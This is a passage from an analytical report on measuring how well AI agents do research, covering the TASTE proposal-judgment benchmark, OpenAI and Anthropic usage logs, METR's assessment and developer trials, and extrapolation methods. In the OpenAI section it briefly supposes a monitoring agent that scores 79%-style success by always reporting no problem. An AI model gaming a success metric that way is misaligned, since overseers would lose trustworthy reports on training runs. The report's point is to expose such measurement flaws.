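A published proof also gives no indication of how many attempts failed. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a certain problem on each independent run. A company that runs it 5,000 times has a 99% chance of at least one solution, since

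1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.993

but four runs would find a solution only 0.4% of the time. The company could announce a historic result while Epoch AI, testing the same model on the same problem, would almost certainly record a failure.

Calculating a success rate requires the number of problems attempted, just as it requires the number of submissions for AI-written papers. Epoch AI built its benchmark partly to provide this number. A fixed list of problems makes the failures visible, although mathematicians chose the list and it covers only certain kinds of problem.

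A proof checker makes a 0.1% success rate useful because it can discard the 999 failures in every 1,000 attempts with almost no effort. Most sciences have no equivalent. If a model proposed 1,000 explanations for why a drug works in some patients and one was right, biologists might need months of experiments to find it. They would need the model, or a colleague, to judge which explanations to test first.

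The proofs also provide little evidence about how well a model can choose problems. Anyone in complexity theory could have named VP versus VNP as a question worth answering. Posing it in the 1970s required someone to see that comparing the two would matter, and a model that answers the question hasn't shown that it could have seen that.

### Judging research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for four-month fellowship projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals. The final set had 45 questions, some written by people, with three AI-written proposals for each.

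Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A 1 meant typical language-model output, and a 5 meant something a full-time safety researcher might propose. Four people scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The scores are also some evidence about AI's ability to generate research ideas. Of the 1,071 scores, only 20 were 5s and 130 were 4s, together 14%. The raters were told in the instructions that Claude had written the proposals, and they had no human-written ones for comparison, so they may have scored them more harshly than a colleague's work. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

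Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched on only 53% of comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, 21% from different weights on importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% from one person misreading a proposal.

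To get more reliable labels, the team kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and used that researcher's preference as the right answer. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped appearances at ten, which left 92. To estimate human accuracy, they compared the labels with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals.

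Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the labels on 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59%, and the others ranged from 41% to 58%. General ability predicted the ranking poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while the much stronger Claude Opus 5 scored 51%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, which scored near chance or below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

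METR's November update also included two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff rated them.

The summary gives two results for evaluation design that are hard to reconcile. METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can possibly pass the bar without being useful, for example if it is competent but tests something METR already measures. The first result might also cover only some of the models. Either way, the results don't show that the newest models have a success rate of zero or that METR would use their designs.

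A fair comparison would also need some human-designed evaluations, rated by staff who didn't know whether a human or a model had designed each one. If METR's own researchers produced a useful design only once in ten attempts, a short run of failures by a model would be weak evidence that it was worse than they are. Kinniment's colleague Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

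### Why the judgment scores are low

One explanation is that developers train models mostly on work that a program can grade. Epoch AI notes that developers have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics. No program can grade a choice between two safety proposals in the same way. The TASTE results fit this explanation, since scores did not clearly improve across models released between October 2025 and July 2026, while time horizons grew rapidly. But small samples, noisy labels and poor elicitation could produce similar results, and the published data allow some rough tests of each.

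#### Small samples

With 92 independent pairs, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) = 5.2 percentage points

so about 95% of guessers would score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 is at the edge of this range, and it was the best of 19 models. A single guesser has about a 4% chance of scoring 60% or more. If 19 models all guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.96¹⁹, or 54%. Fable 5's overall score is therefore weak evidence that it has any research judgment.

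The sample is also too small to show that models have stopped improving, because random variation could easily hide a real rise from 50% to 56%. For the same reason, a score somewhat below 50% doesn't mean that a model's judgment is worse than guessing. Halving the uncertainty would take four times as many pairs, and probably more, because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to attribute to chance, since its standard error is about 7 points if the pairs are independent. However, much of the gap depends on four proposals that each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without them, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 9 points. Most other models scored near 50% or below on these 52 pairs, so the evidence that they trail the researchers is stronger.

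#### Noisy labels

Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, and every researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

which gives q = 0.87. A perfect judge would then match the labels 87% of the time. A model that picks the better proposal with probability m would match them with probability 0.87m + 0.13(1 − m). Setting this equal to 0.60 gives m = 0.64, so noisy labels would lower Fable 5's score by only about 4 points.

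Another check is to compare the pairs where other researchers supported the label with those where they opposed it. Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 supported pairs and 56% on the 16 opposed pairs, while Kimi K3 scored 57% and 56%. If noise were the main problem, both models should have done much better on the supported pairs.

These tests can't detect a bias that the researchers share. All ten researchers came from two organisations that support AI safety research, and two of the ten set 65 of the 92 labels. Their shared preferences might partly reflect fashion, in which case a model could disagree with them and still be right about which project would succeed. The 2025 experiment that Chan and colleagues cite avoided this problem. In that experiment, models sometimes beat experts at predicting how ideas would do on benchmarks. The result favours the training explanation, since the outcomes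 were measurable, but the ideas also came from a different field.

*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes another way to avoid relying on expert opinion. Its benchmark, TastyBench, ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gain citations. It counts a paper's citations in fixed periods, fits a straight line, and uses the slope as the score. The score reflects the reactions of a whole field instead of ten people, but it also depends on how famous the researchers are and how crowded the topic is.

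#### Poor elicitation

Models may have better judgment than they show under a particular set of instructions. Fable 5 scored 46% when it saw only the proposals and 60% when it also saw the researchers' scoring instructions. Its score also rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. In the main test, models predicted how a particular researcher would score the proposals. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgment instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. Kimi K3 reached 66% when it saw the instructions and examples of earlier scores.

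Choosing the best setup for each model after seeing these results would overstate the model's ability, because some of the differences are due to luck. Still, swings of ten points or more are too large to ignore, and the highest of these scores is well below the human estimate of 77%.

The models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although the instructions warned against this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five models by 17 points. It made no difference on average to the other 74 pairs, so the effect on the whole benchmark is at most 17 × 18 ÷ 92, or about 3 points.

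Models also seemed to detect novelty but not use it in forming their preferences. When Baig and colleagues asked which proposal was more novel, the models' answers tracked the researchers' preferences fairly well but were unrelated to the models' own preferences. Better instructions or a little training might help with this more than with an inability to recognise novelty at all.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly short answers without web search. Researchers deciding whether to spend months on a project usually read earlier papers and perhaps run a small experiment first. The test is closer to a first sorting of ideas, and both people and models might do better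 with a day to investigate.

The way the proposals were selected may also have put models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 generated 80 proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, largely by Opus 4.6, reduced these to three. This filtering removed most of the proposals that a model could easily recognise as weak. The remaining proposals differed in ways that at least one model had missed, and similar models might miss them too. Putting some of the rejected proposals back into the test would show how much this matters.

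#### Testing the training explanation

Label noise explains little of the gap, but elicitation and sample size could explain a good part of it, at least for Fable 5. The training explanation is still possible but unconfirmed. METR's evaluation-design task is some evidence against the strongest version of that explanation, because models improved over a year at work that no program can grade. That improvement may have come from skills learned on checkable tasks or from training on experts' ratings.

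Part of the contrast with the mathematical results would remain even if training were perfectly balanced, because a model can make thousands of attempts at a proof and needs only one success, but on TASTE it must give a single verdict on each pair. For a fairer comparison, evaluators could measure how often a model's first attempt at a proof succeeds and how well it predicts which of two approaches will lead to a proof. They could then test both approaches with many runs and a proof checker. This would measure judgment in a field where models have had plenty of training, without expert labels.

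A more direct experiment would train a model on researchers' preferences and test it on proposals left out of the training data. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to evaluate training methods of this kind. If a modest amount of such training brought a model close to 77%, lack of training would be a likely cause of the low scores. The test would also need new raters, because a model trained on the same ten people's preferences could learn which techniques each of them likes. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of past scores, the models' explanations often relied on raters' preferences for particular techniques.

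## Using records and surveys of AI in working research

Researchers at AI companies hand real work to agents every day, and their employers keep logs of it. These logs include tasks that rarely appear in benchmarks, such as finding out why a training run slowed down overnight. However, nobody picked these tasks to represent research as a whole, and a log can't show how the same work would have gone without AI. Trials and surveys of working researchers help provide that comparison.

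### Turning a log into a success rate

A log consists of sessions in which a person makes requests and an agent responds, so an evaluator has to decide what counts as one task. Suppose a researcher asks for a script, rejects two versions and accepts the third. The agent succeeded once in three attempts if each request is a task, or once after two interventions if the whole script is the task. The second count makes more sense because the researcher wanted a working script. A workable rule is that a task starts when someone asks for a new result and ends when they accept it, give up or do the work themselves.

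The evaluator then estimates how long a skilled person would have needed. This is a guess, usually by a language model, because nobody did the work by hand. The estimate should be based on the request alone, because a model that reads the whole session may give a task a short estimate when the agent finished it quickly. That would move successes into the shorter categories and leave failures in the longer ones.

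A researcher's "thanks" is weak evidence of success, because faults often show up later. It is better evidence if the team merged the code or used the experiment's results. Interventions also need a definition. Correcting the agent's method should count as one, but approving its request for another graphics processor probably shouldn't if company rules require the approval anyway.

In many sessions the outcome remains unclear, often because the person simply stopped typing. The table shows an illustrative set of 200 tasks.

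| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Success without intervention | 80 |
| Success after at least one intervention | 40 |
| Failure | 40 |
| Unclear | 40 |

Excluding the unclear cases, the agent's unaided success rate is 80 ÷ 160 = 50%. The true rate could be from 80 ÷ 200 = 40%, if none of the unclear cases was an unaided success, to 120 ÷ 200 = 60%, if all of them were. Counting successes that needed help raises the rate from 50% to 75%. Readers therefore can't interpret a published success rate unless the company explains how it treated interventions and unclear outcomes.

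### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI published its first detailed account of this kind, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, on September 6, 2026. The company had an AI agent classify its researchers' sessions, grouped the tasks by how long they were estimated to take a human, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the last six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

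The next account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on November 18 and gave success rates for work done without human intervention. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Tasks | Period | Unaided success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours | October | 46% |
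| Four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so these rates don't continue the series from September. The share of successes that needed help comes from earlier months and had probably changed by October, so combining it with October's unaided rate of 35% on the longer tasks doesn't show that agents with help succeeded on at least 70% of them.

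The classifier's errors affect the results too. If it recognises a share s of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, then a true success rate p produces a measured rate of

m = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

If, for example, s is 95% and f is 20%, a measured success rate of 46% corresponds to a true rate of 35%, and a measured 23% corresponds to a true rate of 4%. The classifier would overstate the success rate in both months but understate the improvement, which would be 31 points instead of 23. A company can estimate s and f by having people check a random sample of sessions. It should repeat the check for each new model, because a stronger agent's mistakes may be harder to spot.

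The success rates for monitoring (79%) and serving code (25%) differ much more than the lengths of the two tasks do. Part of this gap may come from what counts as success. If 70% of training runs have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 70% of the time. For monitoring, it would be more useful to know how many real problems the agent caught and how many false alarms it raised.

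### When people change what they hand over

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. People choose tasks based on what they expect an agent to manage, and those expectations change as models improve. In the illustrative example below, an agent becomes much better at both easy and hard tasks, but its measured success rate stays the same because a larger share of its tasks are hard.

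| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of easy tasks | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 20% | 75% | 50% |
| October | 80% | 40% | 25% | 50% |

In October the measured rate is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. Researchers have started to trust the agent with hard tasks, which exactly offsets the improvement.

The opposite can happen when researchers learn what an agent is good at and give it more of that work. OpenAI's success rates were 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If an agent did only these two kinds of work and monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of its tasks, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any gain in ability.

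Both effects could have influenced OpenAI's figures. In its September account, OpenAI said that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would tend to lower the measured success rate. It also reported a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, which could raise the rate. Grouping tasks by length removes some of the distortion, but a two-hour monitoring job and a two-hour coding job still fall in the same group.

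An evaluator can correct for a changing mix of tasks by holding the mix fixed. If the October agent in the table had received March's tasks, its success rate would have been 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, compared with 50% in March. This works only if the categories capture what makes tasks hard. A stricter test would be to save a random sample of March's requests, along with the files the agent had at the time, and run the October agent on it.

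Neither correction covers the work that researchers keep for themselves. Suppose they hand over 40% of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents complete 46% of those unaided. The share of all such tasks that agents could complete would then be between 18%, if they would fail every task that people kept, and 78%, if they would succeed at every one. A company could narrow this range by also giving an agent a random sample of the kept tasks.

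OpenAI's researchers keep for themselves much of the work that benchmarks leave out. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which covers six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. OpenAI measured this in tokens, so the share is a poor measure of how much planning influenced the research. An agent may need thousands of tokens to write a program and only a few dozen to advise against running it. Still, OpenAI said that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

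### More agent activity and faster research

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output for each day that people work. But an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed experiment also uses a full agent-workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* also objects that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching increase in scientific output.

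Use has grown quickly since then. At list prices, the median researcher's daily agent use rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the increase in cost may come from more expensive models or from changes in how agents work. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown a good deal too, and researchers with more of it would run more experiments even without agents.

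Speeding up one stage also has a limited effect on a whole project. In the illustrative project used earlier to calculate coverage, AI made implementation four times as fast but cut the total time only from 100 hours to 70, making the whole project 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

Anthropic uses a different measure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it has the same need for human checks as OpenAI's classifier. If the tasks Claude led had taken people no time at all, and AI had not helped with anything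 else, the work would have gone

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. Supervision takes time, which would lower this figure, but AI also helps with tasks that people lead, which would raise it.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR tried to measure research results instead of research activity. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they reviewed results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

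The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1, hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

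Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a part in late 2025. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without the additional help from AI the rate would have been

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

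and AI's additional help made progress 1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6 times as fast. Starting from 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives 1.3. Anthropic's staff already used AI before October 2025, so neither figure compares research with AI to research without it.

The index could also understate how much research itself has sped up, because more computing power improves models even without research advances. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the earlier progress came from growth in compute, and that compute kept growing at the same pace. Research's contribution to the rate would then have risen from 0.5 to 1.4 (1.9 − 0.5), a factor of 2.8.

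These calculations apply to progress on benchmarks, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. The benchmarks behind the index are also increasingly saturated. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

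Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but other experts could have argued for a different interpretation. Without it, anyone who uses the factor of two in a forecast is relying on METR's judgment.

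METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model access, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so METR can't say whether safety research sped up as much as other research.

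### Trials of developers' speed

A randomised trial can separate the effect of AI from other causes. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial ran from February to June 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' mistake still matters for interpreting surveys.

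METR (2026) reported in February on a follow-up study that began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results an unreliable guide to the true effect of AI.

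The main problem was again the choice of tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part, some probably because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. So the trial lost many of the tasks and people that AI would have helped most. A company's log usually has the opposite bias, because people give agents the work that agents are best suited to.

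A small number of missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks and 50% on withheld ones, and the withheld tasks make up 30% of a developer's working time. The overall saving is

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 18%

METR doesn't know how long the withheld tasks would have taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusted for missing tasks and developers, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The 20% is not a best estimate, because the author chose values that favoured AI to see how large the selection effect might be.

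The late-2025 trial had other measurement problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. Some wrote different amounts of tests or documentation depending on whether they could use AI, so the same task didn't always produce the same work. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and leaving unfinished tasks out of the comparison could make working without AI look faster than it was.

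If everyone is given the same task, participants can't choose what to work on. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. They were randomly assigned to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

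This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, which should make it easier to recruit people who rely on it. However, it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from using AI at all. METR also chose the goal, and a script's running time is easy to measure. The result might be quite different if participants first had to decide which part of a research project was worth speeding up.

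### What researchers report

Surveys are inexpensive and can cover work that is hard to measure. In the write-up of a survey published in May, METR (2026) calls surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The survey asked separately about increases in the speed and the value of people's work, which can differ a lot. Suppose AI lets a researcher make plots in one hour that would take ten hours by hand, but the plots are worth only two hours of her time. She makes them ten times as fast but gains only one hour's worth of value, since she would never have made them without AI.

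OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a person with agents is worth 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.7 people without them. But larger teams often duplicate work, and if output grows only with the square root of headcount, the gain is a factor of √1.67 = 1.3. The respondents also knew they wouldn't have to make the trade. When asked about giving up computing power instead of colleagues, their median answer was 30%.

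### How far reported and measured gains agree

The table converts each result into a speed, so that 18% less time becomes 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22.

| Evidence | What it compares | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | Tasks with and without AI | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| METR's trial, late 2025, returning developers | Tasks with and without AI | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
| METR's trial, late 2025, new developers | Tasks with and without AI | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |
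| METR's assessment at Anthropic | Index growth before and after October 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| OpenAI's staff survey | Headcount traded for agents | 1.3–1.7 | |

The measured and reported gains from 2026 all indicate that AI speeds up research, but their sizes are hard to compare. The OpenAI staff's figure of 1.3 to 1.7 is for a team with agents relative to one without them. METR's figure of 1.9 is for a whole company's progress on benchmarks relative to an earlier period when its staff already used AI, and that progress also depends on computing power.

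The early-2025 trial is the best direct comparison because it has both estimated and measured gains for the same people, who got even the direction of the effect wrong. People who have since had another year or more of practice with much better agents may not make the same error, but it is a good reason not to take reported gains at face value. METR (2026) found Anthropic's staff survey a weak basis for conclusions about risk, citing this kind of evidence, the survey's small sample, and the way it framed its questions. Future trials could ask participants to estimate their own gains before they see the results, which would show how much to correct surveys of similar people.

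Reports from inside the companies fit the test results better on research judgment. Staff interviewed by OpenAI still criticised agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop", much as experts had criticised the papers in the shadow evaluations. But their accounts of where ideas come from had begun to change. They credited people with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

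## Estimating ability on work that no benchmark contains

Benchmarks, expert-graded papers and company logs each cover only part of research, so evaluators must estimate the rest to get a figure for the whole job. They can set limits on the unknown part, multiply the success rates of successive stages, adjust benchmark results for the features of real tasks, or convert them using a ratio taken from real work.

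### Limits on overall success

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the untested work. Let C be coverage, p the agent's success rate on covered tasks, and q its success rate on all other tasks. Its overall success rate is

S = Cp + (1 − C)q

If benchmarks cover 40% of the work (C = 0.4) and an agent completes 80% of the covered tasks (p = 0.8), those tasks contribute 0.32 to its overall success rate, S. The agent might fail every other task or complete every one, so S lies between 0.32 and 0.92. This range is always 1 − C wide, whatever the value of p. At the same coverage, even an agent that completes every benchmark task could have an overall rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1.

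Evidence about q can narrow the range a great deal. If expert-graded tests show that q is at most 0.2, the upper limit falls to

0.32 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Experts would have to grade the untested tasks separately to set this limit, because q is the success rate on single tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 15 failures in *Into the Unknown* put its success rate on whole papers below about 18%, but its q could be higher, because an agent could make half of its design decisions well and still never write an acceptable paper.

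The limits also depend on p, which should be the success rate on real work of the covered kind. A benchmark score may be too high. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. If the same were true of all covered tasks, p would fall by half, to 0.4. Assuming q is still at most 0.2, S would then lie between 0.16 and 0.28, entirely below the previous range of 0.32 to 0.44. A bad estimate of p can therefore make the limits on S wrong even when the limit on q is right.

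The range for S also depends on the choice of weights. In the earlier illustrative project, coverage was 54% by working time and 25% by influence. With p = 0.8 and no information about q, S is between 0.43 and 0.89 when weighted by time and between 0.20 and 0.95 when weighted by influence. If the limits on p and q each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the range for S has up to a 10% chance of being wrong.

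### Chains of stages

S is an average over tasks. An agent that completes 44% of tasks may complete almost no projects, because one serious failure can ruin a project. If a project needs every stage to succeed, and the stages are independent, its chance of success is the product of the stages' success rates. Five tested stages at 0.9 each give

0.9⁵ = 0.59

and a sixth, untested stage at 0.1 lowers this to 0.06. Raising all five tested stages to 0.99 would bring the project only to 0.095. An agent can therefore improve a lot on benchmarks and still seldom finish a project.

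Stages are rarely independent, since some projects are easier than others at every stage. Suppose an agent succeeds at 98% of the stages in easy projects and 82% in hard ones, and half of all projects are easy. The average is 90% per stage, but the chance of completing five stages is 64%, compared with 59% if the stages were independent. Dependence can also lower the chance, for example if one stage tends to succeed in the projects where another fails.

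However the stages depend on one another, a project's chance of success can't exceed that of its weakest stage or fall below 1 minus the sum of the stages' failure rates. For the five tested stages, the chance is between 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the sixth stage puts it between 0 and 0.1, so the project is unlikely to succeed under any form of dependence.

Each rate in the chain should be the agent's success rate at that stage when the earlier stages have gone well. Benchmarks that start from a published study measure something close to this, but they give the agent an expert's design. If an agent would successfully implement an expert's design 90% of the time but its own vaguer design only 60% of the time, the chain should use 60%.

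The number of stages also affects the answer. If someone splits each of the five stages in two and keeps 0.9 for every part, the product falls from 0.59 to 0.35, though the agent hasn't changed. The rates have to match the stages as the evaluator defined them. The chain should exclude any stage that can be done badly without making the project fail, such as the literature review.

### When retries help

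An agent with a 10% chance of success at a stage has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. In the example, that would raise the whole project's chance of success from 6% to 38%. But the agent has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy for code that must pass a test and hard for an experimental design.

Suppose an agent writes two designs, each with a 10% chance of being sound, and picks one. If it always recognises the better design, it ends up with a sound one 19% of the time. If it recognises the better one only 60% of the time, which was Claude Fable 5's score on TASTE, the chance is

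0.01 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 11.8%

where 0.01 is the chance that both designs are sound and 0.18 the chance that exactly one is. The second attempt adds less than two percentage points.

Retries also help less if an agent keeps making the same mistake. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model draws each agent's success probability on each task from a beta distribution and uses a correlation ρ to describe how alike repeated attempts are. At ρ = 0 the attempts are independent, and at ρ = 1 they all succeed or all fail. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, ten attempts at the 10% stage have a 26% chance of at least one success, compared with 65% if the attempts were independent, even if the agent recognises success perfectly.

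### METR's messiness ratings

Another approach is to measure how much the features of real work lower success on tested tasks. Kwa and colleagues did this in 2025 by rating METR's longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, involved a limited resource or took place in a changing environment. A task's messiness score was the number of factors present.

The ratings were based on known differences between METR's tasks and real ones. METR's tasks all had automatic scoring and involved no other agents. Few penalized a single mistake or required careful use of a scarce resource, and the environment usually changed only when the agent changed it.

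Among tasks that take people the same time, models did worse on the messier ones. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs, they saw agents struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information. OpenAI's o1 gave up too early in 16 of the 32 failed runs they examined. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, and it showed no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

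Nathan Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's headline should have been that no model exceeded a 30% success rate on the messier half of the tasks, because those tasks are closer to real work. He is right that the messier half was a better guide to what agents could do in a job at the time. But a raw success rate can also reflect the length of the tasks, which is why Kwa and colleagues controlled for length. All of these models also date from 2025 or earlier.

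A lower level is compatible with the same trend. Near a 50% success rate, 8 percentage points correspond to a fall of about 0.32 in the logarithm of the odds. With β = 0.6, each factor then divides the time horizon by

2^(0.32/0.6) = 1.45

and three additional factors divide it by about 3. As with a constant error in the human times, a constant divisor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

METR's November update also found that models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. The evidence on how fast they are improving at such tasks is more mixed. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. One of his examples is LMCA, a Redwood Research benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts score each argument, and over three years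 the scores models give have steadily moved closer to the experts' scores. Another is Harvey LAB, a set of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

LMCA is the best of these examples, because success depends on expert judgment and the record covers several years. One benchmark of research taste is weaker evidence, because models design experiments that reach a given result with less computing power, a useful skill but one whose outcome a program can measure. Spending on legal AI and sales of AI-written books are also weaker evidence, because they reflect demand as well as ability. Todd also accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, and TASTE found no clear improvement across models released over nine months. So abilities on some hard-to-check work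 are clearly rising, but it's much less certain that they are rising as fast as coding ability.

### Carrying results to tasks outside the tested range

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Applying their result to writing research papers therefore means extrapolating to tasks messier than any they tested.

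The answer then depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with 3 factors, and an evaluator wants to estimate its success rate on tasks of the same length with 12. Subtracting 8 percentage points for each of the nine additional factors gives −12%, which is impossible. Subtracting 0.32 from the log odds for each factor gives 8%. Nine additional factors would divide the time horizon by about 28. The two methods give similar answers within the tested range, so the data are little help in choosing between them outside that range.

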